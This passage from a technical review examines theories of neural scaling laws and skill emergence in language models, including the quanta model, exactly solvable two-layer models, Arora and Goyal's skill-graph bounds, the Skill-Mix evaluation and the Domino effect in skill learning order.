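The measured exponents did not match the formulas exactly. For training steps, the exponent was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. This was partly because the time needed to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time than expected. But this alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the rest, since the loss falls to zero once the network has learned all 500.

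In runs with other values of α, the size exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was higher than predicted for small α, probably because the researchers stopped each run when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with D about as predicted.

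The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve. It is weaker evidence about language, because the researchers chose the skills and their frequencies, and because parity tasks don't allow partial progress.

### An exact solution

Michaud and colleagues assumed how long each quantum takes to learn. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it from training by replacing the network with a simpler model:

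f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + …

Each function g_k gives the correct answer on subtask k and zero on all the others. The numbers a_k and b_k represent weights in two successive layers. Training minimizes the squared error, which only requires bringing each product a_k b_k to the right value.

Multiplying two weights is what makes learning sudden. The gradient of a_k is proportional to b_k, and the gradient of b_k is proportional to a_k. When both are small, neither grows quickly, but as they grow they speed each other up. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this feedback between layers explains several kinds of abrupt change in neural networks. If r is the share of a skill present at the start, the share learned after training time t is

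share learned = 1/(1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−c p_k t))

with the same constant c for every skill. If r is one in a million, going from 10% to 90% learned takes only a 1.4-fold increase in training time. If r is one in a thousand, it takes a 1.9-fold increase. A mode in a random-feature model, which has only one trainable layer, takes a 22-fold increase to remove the same share of its error. How suddenly a skill appears therefore depends on how small the initial weights are.

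The frequency p_k enters the formula only as p_k t, so a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long to learn. Nam and colleagues thus proved, for the simplified model, the rule that Michaud and colleagues assumed for training steps. They also proved the exponents for size, data and training time, calculated the coefficients, and worked out how large the other resources must be for each law to hold.

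They added a law for compute C, which is proportional to model size N times training time t. The best use of compute is to train just long enough to learn the N-th skill, so t grows as N^(α+1) and compute grows as N^(α+2). The loss then falls as C^(−α/(α+2)), and the best model size grows as C^(1/(α+2)). For α between 0.083 and 0.35, the model-size exponent is between 0.48 and 0.43, slightly below the 0.5 Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

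The simplified model has its skills built in, whereas a real network has to discover them. Nam and colleagues therefore added one constant for each resource and measured it on a two-layer network trained on a single subtask:

| Resource | Constant measured on one subtask |
|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower than with built-in skills |
| Data | The network needs 800 examples of the subtask |
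| Model size | The network needs 4 hidden units |

With these constants and the known frequencies, they closely predicted when a network trained on five subtasks would learn each one, for all three resources. A transformer trained on parity problems also began to learn them at times that grew as k^(α+1).

This is a small working example of forecasting skills. It depended on the researchers knowing the frequency of every subtask and on all the subtasks being equally hard, so that a threshold measured on one applied to the rest.

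The predictions were least accurate about the shape of the transitions. Real networks took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because several hidden units contributed to it at different speeds. With far fewer than 800 examples, they learned less than predicted, so they improved more abruptly as data increased. The results for model size varied between runs because some networks used hidden units for a rarer subtask before a more common one.

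### Skills that the network has to discover

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for a network without built-in skills. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and each skill is a fixed nonlinear response to one hidden direction in the input. The correct answer is the sum of these responses, weighted by strengths that decrease from skill to skill. The network has two layers and small random initial weights, and it is trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fresh example at each step.

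Unlike in a parity problem, every input involves every skill, and any of the student's units could move toward any of the hidden directions. Ren and colleagues proved that the skills nevertheless hardly interfere with each other during training. While the weights are small, the units barely affect one another. Once a unit has learned a direction, that direction disappears from the remaining error and no longer attracts other units.

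The student makes almost no progress on a skill for most of the time it takes to learn it, then learns it within a short interval. As d grows, this interval becomes negligible compared with the wait before it. A student with m units can learn about m skills, up to a logarithmic factor. This supports the assumption that the number of quanta is proportional to a network's capacity.

Each skill contributes the square of its strength to the loss, so the exponents follow if these squares fall as k^(−(α+1)). The exponent for width is then α, as in the quanta model. With a fixed learning rate, the exponent for training steps is 2α/(α+1), twice the value that Michaud and colleagues derived, because the learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's strength and not to its square. When the learning rate is adjusted to the number of examples, the exponent is α/(α+1), the value they derived.

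The order of learning depends partly on luck. The student learns a skill early if the skill is strong or if one of the student's units happens to start out pointing in nearly the right direction. It can therefore learn a skill before a slightly stronger one. This supports Michaud and colleagues' suggestion that initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

The proof still assumes the power law in the strengths. It also requires hidden directions at right angles to each other, far fewer skills than input dimensions, and a response function that is hard to learn, meaning that it is uncorrelated with any linear or quadratic function of the input. This lack of correlation is why the student goes so long without visible progress. The theorem therefore establishes sudden learning only for hard skills.

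### A moving frontier

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, generalize the quanta model by leaving out the details of the network. They rank the patterns in the data by frequency and define a frontier, the rank that separates learned patterns from unlearned ones. The reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the patterns beyond the frontier, so its exponent depends only on how fast the frontier moves. If pattern frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), the results are:

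| Resource | The frontier moves as | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Model size N | N^γ, with γ at most 1 | γα |
| Data D | D^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |
| Training steps T | T^(1/(h(α+1))) | α/(h(α+1)) |

The constant γ measures how efficiently an architecture uses its parameters, and h measures how strongly training favors common patterns. The original quanta model is the case where both equal 1.

They show that the number of examples required to learn a pattern changes the coefficient of the data law but not its exponent. More importantly, they show that the exponent for training steps doesn't depend on the shape of the learning curve for individual patterns, as long as all patterns have the same curve on a suitably rescaled time axis. The exponent is therefore the same whether patterns are learned gradually or suddenly.

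Zou and colleagues still assume the power law in frequencies, the learning order and the rule for capacity. They tested the theory on synthetic data with 1,000 distinct tokens and measured γ ≈ 0.53 and h ≈ 2.03. The measured h agrees with their analysis of deep linear networks, which gives at least 2. At the measured γ, doubling the number of learned patterns took almost four times as many parameters.

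They also argue that the framework reconciles Kaplan and colleagues' advice, to put most new compute into model size, with the more balanced Chinchilla rule. In their account, training steps are the bottleneck in the first case and data in the second. But when training steps are the bottleneck, their formulas imply that the best model size scales with compute as C^(1/(1 + γh(α+1))). With the constants from their experiment, where α was 0.5, this is C^0.38, far from the C^0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

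None of these three papers explains why skill frequencies should follow a power law. Brill offers a possible reason based on percolation theory, which describes how randomly linked points join into clusters. Depending on the conditions, the data form either one dominant manifold or many separate clusters. The sizes of these clusters follow a power law, and the clusters could correspond to quanta.

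### Comparing the size and data exponents

The quanta model makes one prediction that researchers can test without a list of skills. Since α_N = α and α_D = α/(α+1), the size exponent determines the data exponent:

| Fit | Size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
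| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, natural text | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, word pairs | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Wadell and colleagues, molecules | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The measured data exponent is higher than predicted in every row. In three of the six it is also higher than the size exponent, which the model does not allow. Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla values were slightly closer to their formula than to equal exponents. The later refit reverses this, since its data exponent of 0.37 is much closer to its size exponent of 0.35 than to the predicted 0.26. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies of other kinds of data and found the results too messy to support or contradict the model.

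A lower value of γ would allow the data exponent to exceed the size exponent. With γ = 0.53, the refitted Chinchilla size exponent implies a data exponent of 0.40, close to the measured 0.37. But the same value worsens the prediction for word pairs, moving it from 0.49 to 0.65. If γ can vary with the kind of data, the comparison no longer tests the model.

### Losses on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in the Pythia models, which come in several sizes trained on the same text. They recorded the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on each of about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law in parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, similar to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The largest model did not follow this trend, so Michaud and colleagues left it out of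 the fit.

If α is 0.083, the exponent for training steps should be about 0.077. The measured values for individual Pythia models were lower, between 0.037 and 0.06.

In the simplest version of the model, every token has one of two losses, depending on whether the network has learned its quantum. In real networks, losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger networks reached them on more tokens, as the theory suggests. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, and there was no clear gap between learned and unlearned tokens.

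On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics to describe this difference, calling a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. By this interpretation, most tokens in natural text are polygenic, although the derivation of the exponents treats every token as monogenic.

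Even the sudden drops are uncertain evidence. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each size, so a drop on a single token could come from random variation between runs.

### Finding quanta by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to list the quanta of a language model. Their method uses the gradient of the loss on each token, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. If the network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. Clustering tokens by the angles between their gradients should therefore group those that depend on the same skill.

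They applied this to the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, since it must already have the skills for those. They excluded tokens that it could have copied from a repeated phrase. Many of the 400 clusters had a recognizable theme. One contained numbers that continued a numerical sequence. In most of the others, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. For a model trained on simple stories, one cluster consisted of commas after opening phrases such as "a few moments later".

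Cluster sizes provide a rough test of the third hypothesis. With α = 0.083, cluster size should follow a power law in rank with slope −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two values compatible.

The test is too imprecise to give the theory much support. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and the Chinchilla fit's 0.34. On the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is larger than the stated uncertainty, even though the skills in the parity data are perfectly separate.

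### Which skills, in what order and how suddenly

The quanta model provides answers to all three questions about skills, at least in form. Models learn quanta in order of frequency, and they learn each one suddenly. If each quantum takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has the N/c most frequent quanta. A model trained on D tokens has every quantum that appears in at least τ of them.

The quanta model derives both the exponent and these answers from the same hypotheses, which other theories failed to do. But the answers nearly restate the hypotheses. The first hypothesis is that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and the second gives the order in which quanta are learned. The models of Nam and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues add more here than the original paper does, because in them gradient descent produces both the order and the suddenness of learning.

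The quanta model can also account for why performance on some benchmark tasks improves gradually as models get larger, while performance on others jumps suddenly. According to Michaud and colleagues, performance jumps if a task depends on one quantum or on several with similar frequencies, and improves gradually if the task depends on quanta with widely different frequencies. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small steps.

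### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Suppose that a skill helps with one token in a billion and that a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The skill should then appear when the training set reaches

D = τ/p = 1,000 × 1 billion = 1 trillion tokens

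A network trained on 300 billion tokens would have seen only about 300 examples, too few to learn the skill. If the developer removed nine tenths of the relevant text, the network would need 10 trillion tokens to learn it.

This forecast uses the frequency and the threshold but not the scaling exponent, so a developer could make it without fitting a loss curve. It is only as certain as those two inputs. If the true threshold is 10,000 examples rather than 1,000, the model needs ten times as much data as forecast to learn the skill.

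The exponent does matter for forecasts of model size, because the size at which a skill appears depends on how many other skills are more common. If one skill appears at a certain model size, a skill that is 1,000 times rarer should appear at a size 1,000^(1/(α+1)) times larger. That is about 590 times larger if α is 0.083 and about 170 times if α is 0.34. The predicted size therefore differs more than threefold between these two exponents, even if the frequencies of both skills are known exactly.

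Both forecasts assume that all skills are equally hard. If one skill is ten times more common than another but needs 100 times as many examples, it is learned later. For parity problems with three relevant bits, Nam and colleagues could measure the threshold on one skill and apply it to the others. But there is no reason to expect the same threshold for remembering a capital city and for multiplying two numbers.

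### Missing lists, shared tokens and gradual learning

No one has a list of the quanta of natural language or their frequencies. Clustering by gradients cannot produce one in advance, because it only finds skills that a model already has. At its present scale it also cannot find rare skills, because a sample of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly contain no example of a skill used once in a billion tokens. Collecting ten examples would take about 10 billion tokens, and comparing every token with every other, as the method does, would take about 10^20 comparisons.

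For some skills, such as addition, researchers could count the relevant problems in a training set, train several models on different amounts of the data, and check whether the skill appears at the predicted point. However, the frequency that matters is how often a skill improves a prediction, which is harder to count than how often a topic comes up. For example, a paragraph about a bank balance may require addition without containing a plus sign.

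Polygenic tokens, which several quanta help predict, are a further problem because it is unclear how much of the improvement belongs to each quantum. The weight of a quantum may then depend on which others the network has already learned, in which case the loss is no longer a simple sum over skills. The quanta model also treats quanta as independent, although a network may have to learn one skill before another.

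The theory also treats network size and data as separate limits on the number of quanta learned, so extra parameters do not reduce the number of examples that a skill requires. In practice, however, larger networks learn more from the same amount of data, which lets developers trade size for data.

The most basic doubt is whether learning is discrete. The 2023 paper calls discreteness probably its riskiest assumption. Loss on most tokens falls gradually, and the paper concedes that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than large numbers of hidden steps. Michaud returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*.

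To test whether loss on some tokens really drops suddenly as models grow, Michaud and colleagues propose training several models at each size with different random seeds and averaging their loss on those tokens. If the average still drops at one size, gradual progress on those tokens is probably impossible. If it declines smoothly, the apparent jumps came from differences between individual runs. Even a smooth average would leave some doubt, though. Ren and colleagues showed that a network's initial weights can affect when it learns a skill, and averaging over many sudden transitions at slightly different sizes would also produce a smooth curve. Researchers would therefore have to examine the individual runs as well.

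## From the loss curve to skills: Arora and Goyal's argument

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take the scaling law as given and work out what a falling loss implies about skills, whereas the quanta model derives the loss curve from skills. They make no assumption about why the loss falls, so their argument is compatible with any of the earlier derivations of the exponent.

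### Texts, skills and questions

Arora and Goyal divide the test text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece requires k skills. They represent this as a graph with skills on one side, pieces of text on the other, and a link from each piece to every skill it requires. The theory does not require a list of the skills, but it assumes that the k skills for each piece are drawn at random from the full set, in which some skills may be more common than others.

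Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands each piece. Arora and Goyal use a classic example from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The question is who feared violence. To answer, a reader has to work out what "they" refers to, understand "because", and know something about councilmen and demonstrations. A model that gives each option a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats on this question, all of it reducible because a human reader is certain of the answer.

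A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on pieces of text that use that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on pieces that use all of them. If a model fails a piece that needs five skills, the failure counts against all five skills and all ten pairs, even if only one skill was at fault. The definition therefore tends to understate what a model can do.

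### From lower loss to a bound on skills

Arora and Goyal count a piece as failed if the average loss on its questions is at least 1/2. Let δ be the average of this loss over all pieces. If more than a share 2δ of the pieces failed, those pieces alone would push the average above δ. The failed share, θ, is therefore at most 2δ. For example, if δ is 0.025, at most 5% of pieces fail.

These failures might be spread evenly over the skills or concentrated on a few. Training could produce either pattern, so the theorem has to hold for every possible set of failed pieces. Suppose that a share a of the skills each have b times as many links to failed pieces as an average skill. Random links make this unlikely for any particular set of failed pieces, but there are many possible sets. Comparing the two effects gives the condition

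kθK > H(θ)

where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ) measures how many sets of failed pieces are possible, and K = ab log₂ b + (1 − ab) log₂[(1 − ab)/(1 − a)] measures how unlikely the concentration is. When the condition holds and there are many pieces, almost certainly no set of failures is that concentrated. At least a share 1 − a of the skills then have a failure rate of at most bθ.

One of the paper's examples is a model for which at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most 16%. With eight skills per piece, this corresponds to θ = 0.05. Setting a = 0.2 and b = 3.3 gives 0.287 on the left of the condition and 0.286 on the right, so the condition just holds, and bθ is about 0.16. The same calculation for larger failed shares gives:

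| Share of pieces failed | Highest failure rate among the best 80% of skills | Competence of those skills |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | at least 44% |
| 10% | 31% | at least 69% |
| 5% | 16% | at least 84% |

### Combining skills

To extend the theorem to combinations of t skills, Arora and Goyal join t random pieces into one longer piece. A model fails the longer piece if it fails any part of it, so it fails at most a share tθ of the longer pieces. Each longer piece uses tk random skills, which they group into k random combinations of t skills. The theorem then applies to combinations, with tθ in place of θ. For a model that fails 5% of the original pieces, the table's last row describes single skills, the middle row pairs and the first row sets of four.

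Therefore, if the loss falls by a factor of t, the bound for combinations of t skills becomes what it used to be for single skills. Under the original Chinchilla law, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halves the reducible loss. Each step like this takes about 100 times as much compute and doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at a given guaranteed competence.

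A larger scaling exponent therefore means faster growth in the number of skills a model can combine. If the exponent were 0.5 for both model size and data, each tenfold increase in scale would triple that number instead of doubling it.

Arora and Goyal illustrate the rule with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold steps, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should handle most sets of eight skills. There are more than 10^27 such sets, far more than the training text could contain, so the model must have learned to handle combinations that were not in its training text.

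Arora and Goyal note that the doubling rule is only a lower bound, and their definitions imply a stronger one. A failed piece counts against every combination it uses, so if all skills are equally common, the average failure rate is θ for single skills, pairs and sets of four. By this definition, competence at pairs does not lag behind competence at single skills. At most a fifth of the sets can have a failure rate above five times the average. With θ = 5%, at least 80% of sets of four therefore have a competence of at least 75%, compared with 44% in the table. The doubling describes how one proved bound changes with scale, and real abilities need not grow at that rate.

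### How many skills, but not which

The theorem holds for every possible set of failures, so it cannot identify which skills a model lacks. If each piece of text uses eight skills and a model fails on 5% of pieces, those failures could be all the pieces that use any of 64 particular skills out of 10,000. The loss would be the same whether the 64 included arithmetic or irony.

The theory provides a little information about the order in which skills are learned. When skills differ in frequency, the theorem limits the total frequency of the poorly learned ones, so a very common skill cannot be among them. Arora and Goyal conclude that frequent skills tend to reach competence sooner. They also allow the text to have several clusters, such as news, science and code, but they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each one. The bounds improve smoothly as the loss falls, which fits their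 view that most abilities emerge slowly rather than suddenly.

### Does excess loss show up as wrong answers?

To link next-token loss to the questions, Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on the questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of the reducible loss. They prove a weaker result. If the reducible loss at some position is ε, there is a two-choice question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). For ε = 0.05, that limit is 32%. Halving ε lowers the limit by a factor of only 1.4, so this result alone would not give the doubling rule. The question is also artificial, since the model has to pick which of two long lists contains the next word.

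The evidence on the assumption is mixed. Du and colleagues found that loss tracked scores on their benchmarks, but Nakamura and colleagues found that it did not track scores on school mathematics problems. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. They add that multiple-choice questions test some skills poorly. For example, one of the options in a question about irony gives the joke away.

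Even if the assumption holds, the guarantees for real models are weak. The reducible loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model is about 0.25 nats per token in the original fit, which allows up to 50% of pieces to fail, and 0.15 in the refit, which allows up to 30%. With eight skills per piece, the 30% bound guarantees a competence of only about 20% for the best 80% of skills, and the 50% bound guarantees nothing.

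### Are skills attached at random?

Random attachment prevents failures from concentrating on a few skills. Winograd's example makes random attachment plausible, since sentences with ambiguous pronouns can be about almost anything. But some skills tend to occur together. Understanding a text that uses calculus almost always requires algebra, and seldom requires knowledge of sonnets.

In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026), Wei, Du and colleagues start from the premise that a few combinations of skills are common and most are rare. They grouped skills by how often they occur together, then used the groups to choose combinations for training examples. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions after training on these examples, compared with 30.8 after training on random pairs.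 This suggests that the groupings matter, but it does not refute the theorem, because the result concerns which training data work best.

Clusters partly answer the objection that skills don't mix at random across all text, because skills can still mix at random within a cluster such as mathematics. The guarantee then covers only combinations that occur within a cluster, and only in text like the training data, so it does not cover a request to combine calculus with sonnets.

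### The Skill-Mix evaluation

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested combinations directly. They chose 101 language skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each test picks k skills and a topic at random and asks a model to illustrate all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. For full marks, the text must also make sense and stay on topic. Each model attempted 100 combinations, with three tries at each, and only the best try counted. These are the shares that earned full marks from GPT-4 as grader:

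| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The stricter version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer mentions by name.

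Chen and Arora's (2024) lecture slides, *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, describe the doubling prediction as verified by these results. The results show that stronger models combine more skills, but they hardly test the predicted rate. Only the LLaMA-2 models share training data, and the largest of them did no better than the middle one on three skills. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot calculate how many doublings to expect. Size alone also predicted performance poorly across model families, as a 180-billion-parameter Falcon model did worse than a 70-billion-parameter Xwin model.

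The scoring rule accounts for part of the decline as k increases. On tests with six skills, GPT-4 earned 84% of the points for individual skills. If it succeeded at each skill independently at that rate, it would succeed at all six 35% of the time, not far above the 29% observed.

Scores also depended on the grader. With LLaMA-2 as grader instead of GPT-4, GPT-4's score on six skills barely changed, at 27%, but the largest LLaMA-2 model's score on three skills rose from 2% to 47%. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 the more reliable grader, though both showed some bias toward their own model family. Human grading did not easily solve the problem, because five researchers' grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

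Yu and colleagues also used the test to argue that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", a term that Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for a model that recombines its training text without regard to meaning. They estimated, from how often the skills and topics appear in a large public dataset, that the training text could contain at most 7% of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic, and 0.1% of those with six skills. Even in the stricter version of the test, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so many of its successes must have been new combinations. But the estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which they checked only for pairs. If skills cluster, the training text could contain more of these combinations than estimated.

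Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton found the argument convincing and that the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck considered its assumptions reasonable. Arora told the magazine that the work is evidence of originality, not accuracy.

Later experiments show that fine-tuning, as well as scale, can improve a model's ability to combine skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4, each illustrating one to three skills. On skills from categories left out of the multi-skill examples, the model's success rate rose from 4% to 37% when combining three skills and from 1% to 9% when combining four. The gains persisted when a different model, Claude 3 Opus, did the grading. Zhao and colleagues note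 that the theory does not cover such results. A forecast based on pre-training loss would not have predicted these gains.

*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) used Skill-Mix to test whether a model can combine skills that it learned separately as new vocabulary items. It tested a training method and did not rerun Skill-Mix on the strongest new models, so it does not show whether the number of skills has kept doubling.

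### Abilities that appear at a connectivity threshold

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) adds a learning process to the graph model so that abilities appear suddenly. In its simplest form, a learner can pick up a new skill from a text only if it already has all the other skills the text needs. Each skill learned makes more texts usable, which can start a cascade. With an average of four skills per text, the share of texts the learner fails to understand drops sharply at about 1.5 training texts per skill, and with five, it does so at about 2.5.

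Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, build on this process. In their model, a network learns concepts from text, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its size. Skills are arranged in levels above the concepts. To acquire a skill, the network needs a related concept and all of the skill's prerequisites one level down. Two skills at the same level become linked once their concepts have occurred together often enough in the training text.

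Nayak and Varshney then assume that links carry over: a network that can combine A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. It can therefore combine any skills that a chain of links connects. If links form at random and each skill has c of them on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

For c below 1, the only solution is zero, which means that the skills form many small, separate groups. Above 1, a single group quickly takes in most of them. A task that needs m skills succeeds at least when all m are in this group, which has probability γ^m:

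| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the largest group | Minimum accuracy on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

More training text creates more links, so accuracy can rise steeply over a narrow range of scale. A task that draws on many neighboring levels improves more smoothly, because each level has its own threshold. If the levels fall into widely separated groups, accuracy rises, flattens and rises again, so a plateau would not prove that an ability has stopped improving.

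Nayak and Varshney derive the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, which Arora and Goyal take as given. But Nayak and Varshney obtain only a lower bound on the reducible loss, and this bound lies below the measured curve, so they do not predict the scaling exponent.

The suddenness depends on the assumption that links between skills carry over, which is doubtful. A writer who can combine metaphor with irony, and irony with statistics, may still struggle to put statistics into a metaphor. Skill-Mix provides a rough check. If accuracy on m skills equaled γ^m, GPT-4's 94% on pairs would imply a γ of 0.97 and an accuracy of 83% on six skills, far above the 29% it achieved. The comparison is not decisive, because fitting six skills into five sentences is also difficult for other reasons.

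The skills in the connectivity model are also unnamed. Nayak and Varshney illustrate it with 100 levels of 1,000 interchangeable skills and choose the number of prerequisites and required co-occurrences themselves. To forecast a real ability, researchers would have to identify its level and prerequisites, then count how often the relevant concepts appear together in the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related approach in which the nodes are regularities of a grammar and an ability appears when enough of them connect. In a synthetic grammar, researchers know the regularities in advance, so they can change them and check whether the threshold moves as predicted.

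## Dependencies between skills and the order in which models learn them

The quanta model predicts that a network learns skills in order from most to least frequent, and it treats the skills as independent. Both claims are doubtful. Skills can compete for the same training updates, and a network may be unable to learn some of them until it has learned others. Researchers have studied both effects in small networks and begun to measure the order in which language models learn skills. A theory that predicts skills as well as loss would have to reproduce this order.

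### The Domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a two-layer network on two independent parity problems, one of them ten times as common as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made little progress on the rarer problem until it had finished learning the common one, and then learned it quickly. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

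Their Geometry model traces the effect to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of parameters, and the skill level s is how far the parameters have moved in that direction. The loss is the sum of p(1 − s)² over all skills, where p is a skill's frequency. With two skills, learning goes as follows:

1. At the start, the common skill's gradient is ten times as large as the rare skill's, because each gradient is proportional to frequency.
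2. Plain gradient descent follows the sum of the two gradients. Both skills improve from the start, the rare one ten times more slowly.
3. Sign descent, a simplified version of the widely used Adam optimizer, keeps only the sign of each component of the sum. Suppose that the common skill pushes a weight up with strength 1 and the rare skill pushes it down with strength 0.1. The weight moves up by a fixed step, and the rare skill has no influence.
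4. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes. The rare skill's push of 0.1 now decides the sign, and the weight moves down by the same fixed step. The rare skill therefore improves as fast as the common one did.

With sign descent, the model finishes learning the second skill at about twice the time it finishes the first, however rare the second skill is. With plain gradient descent, the second skill's learning time grows as 1/p, where p is its frequency, and Adam falls in between.

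The Resource model leaves out the directions and treats learning as a fixed supply that the skills share in proportion to their gradients. If u_i is the share of skill i that the network has yet to learn, then

rate at which u_i falls = η p_i u_i / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ is the part of the supply lost to noise. It follows that u_i^(1/p_i) is the same for every skill. If one skill is ten times as common as another, only 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of it remains unlearned when the network has learned half of the rarer one. Plain gradient descent on the same loss gives the same relation. For independent skills, the optimizer therefore changes the timing but not the order.

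The Domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and very unequal frequencies. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same time. Nam and colleagues also describe learning in stages, but they expect almost no interaction between the skills. In the Domino model, the stages exist because common skills delay the learning of rare ones.

### Equal exponents for size and training time

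For skill frequencies that fall as k^(−(α+1)), the Domino model gives the same size exponent as the quanta model, α, because both assume that the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to model size. They differ on training time:

| Model | Time to learn n skills | Exponent for training time | Exponent for α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | n^(α+1) | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |
| Domino | n | α | 0.40 |

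In a single pass through the data, the number of training steps is proportional to the amount of data, so the Domino model predicts equal exponents for model size and data. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that this prediction matches the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, better than the quanta formula does. But the manifold and random-feature theories also predict equal exponents, so the match does not favor the Domino model over them.

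In tests on 500 parity problems, the exponents depended on Adam's settings, and with the best settings they tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α. A partial Domino effect could also explain why rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected in the original quanta experiments.

The order becomes less regular when there are more skills than parameters, because the skills' directions must then overlap. In simulations of the Geometry model, some skills never improved, and others became worse than guessing because stronger skills moved the parameters in the wrong direction. With the Lion optimizer, the model learned some rare skills while failing at more common ones. Overlap also raised the size exponent. For frequencies proportional to 1/k, the quanta and Domino models both give an exponent of zero, while a simulation with 1,000 skills gave about 0.34. This matches the original Chinchilla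 value, but one match is weak evidence.

### Skills that need other skills

In another experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave a network three equally frequent problems: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The first two answers together determine the third. The network began to make progress on the third problem right after it had mastered the other two. It had evidently built on the first two answers, because it learned the third problem much later when that problem involved four unrelated bits instead.

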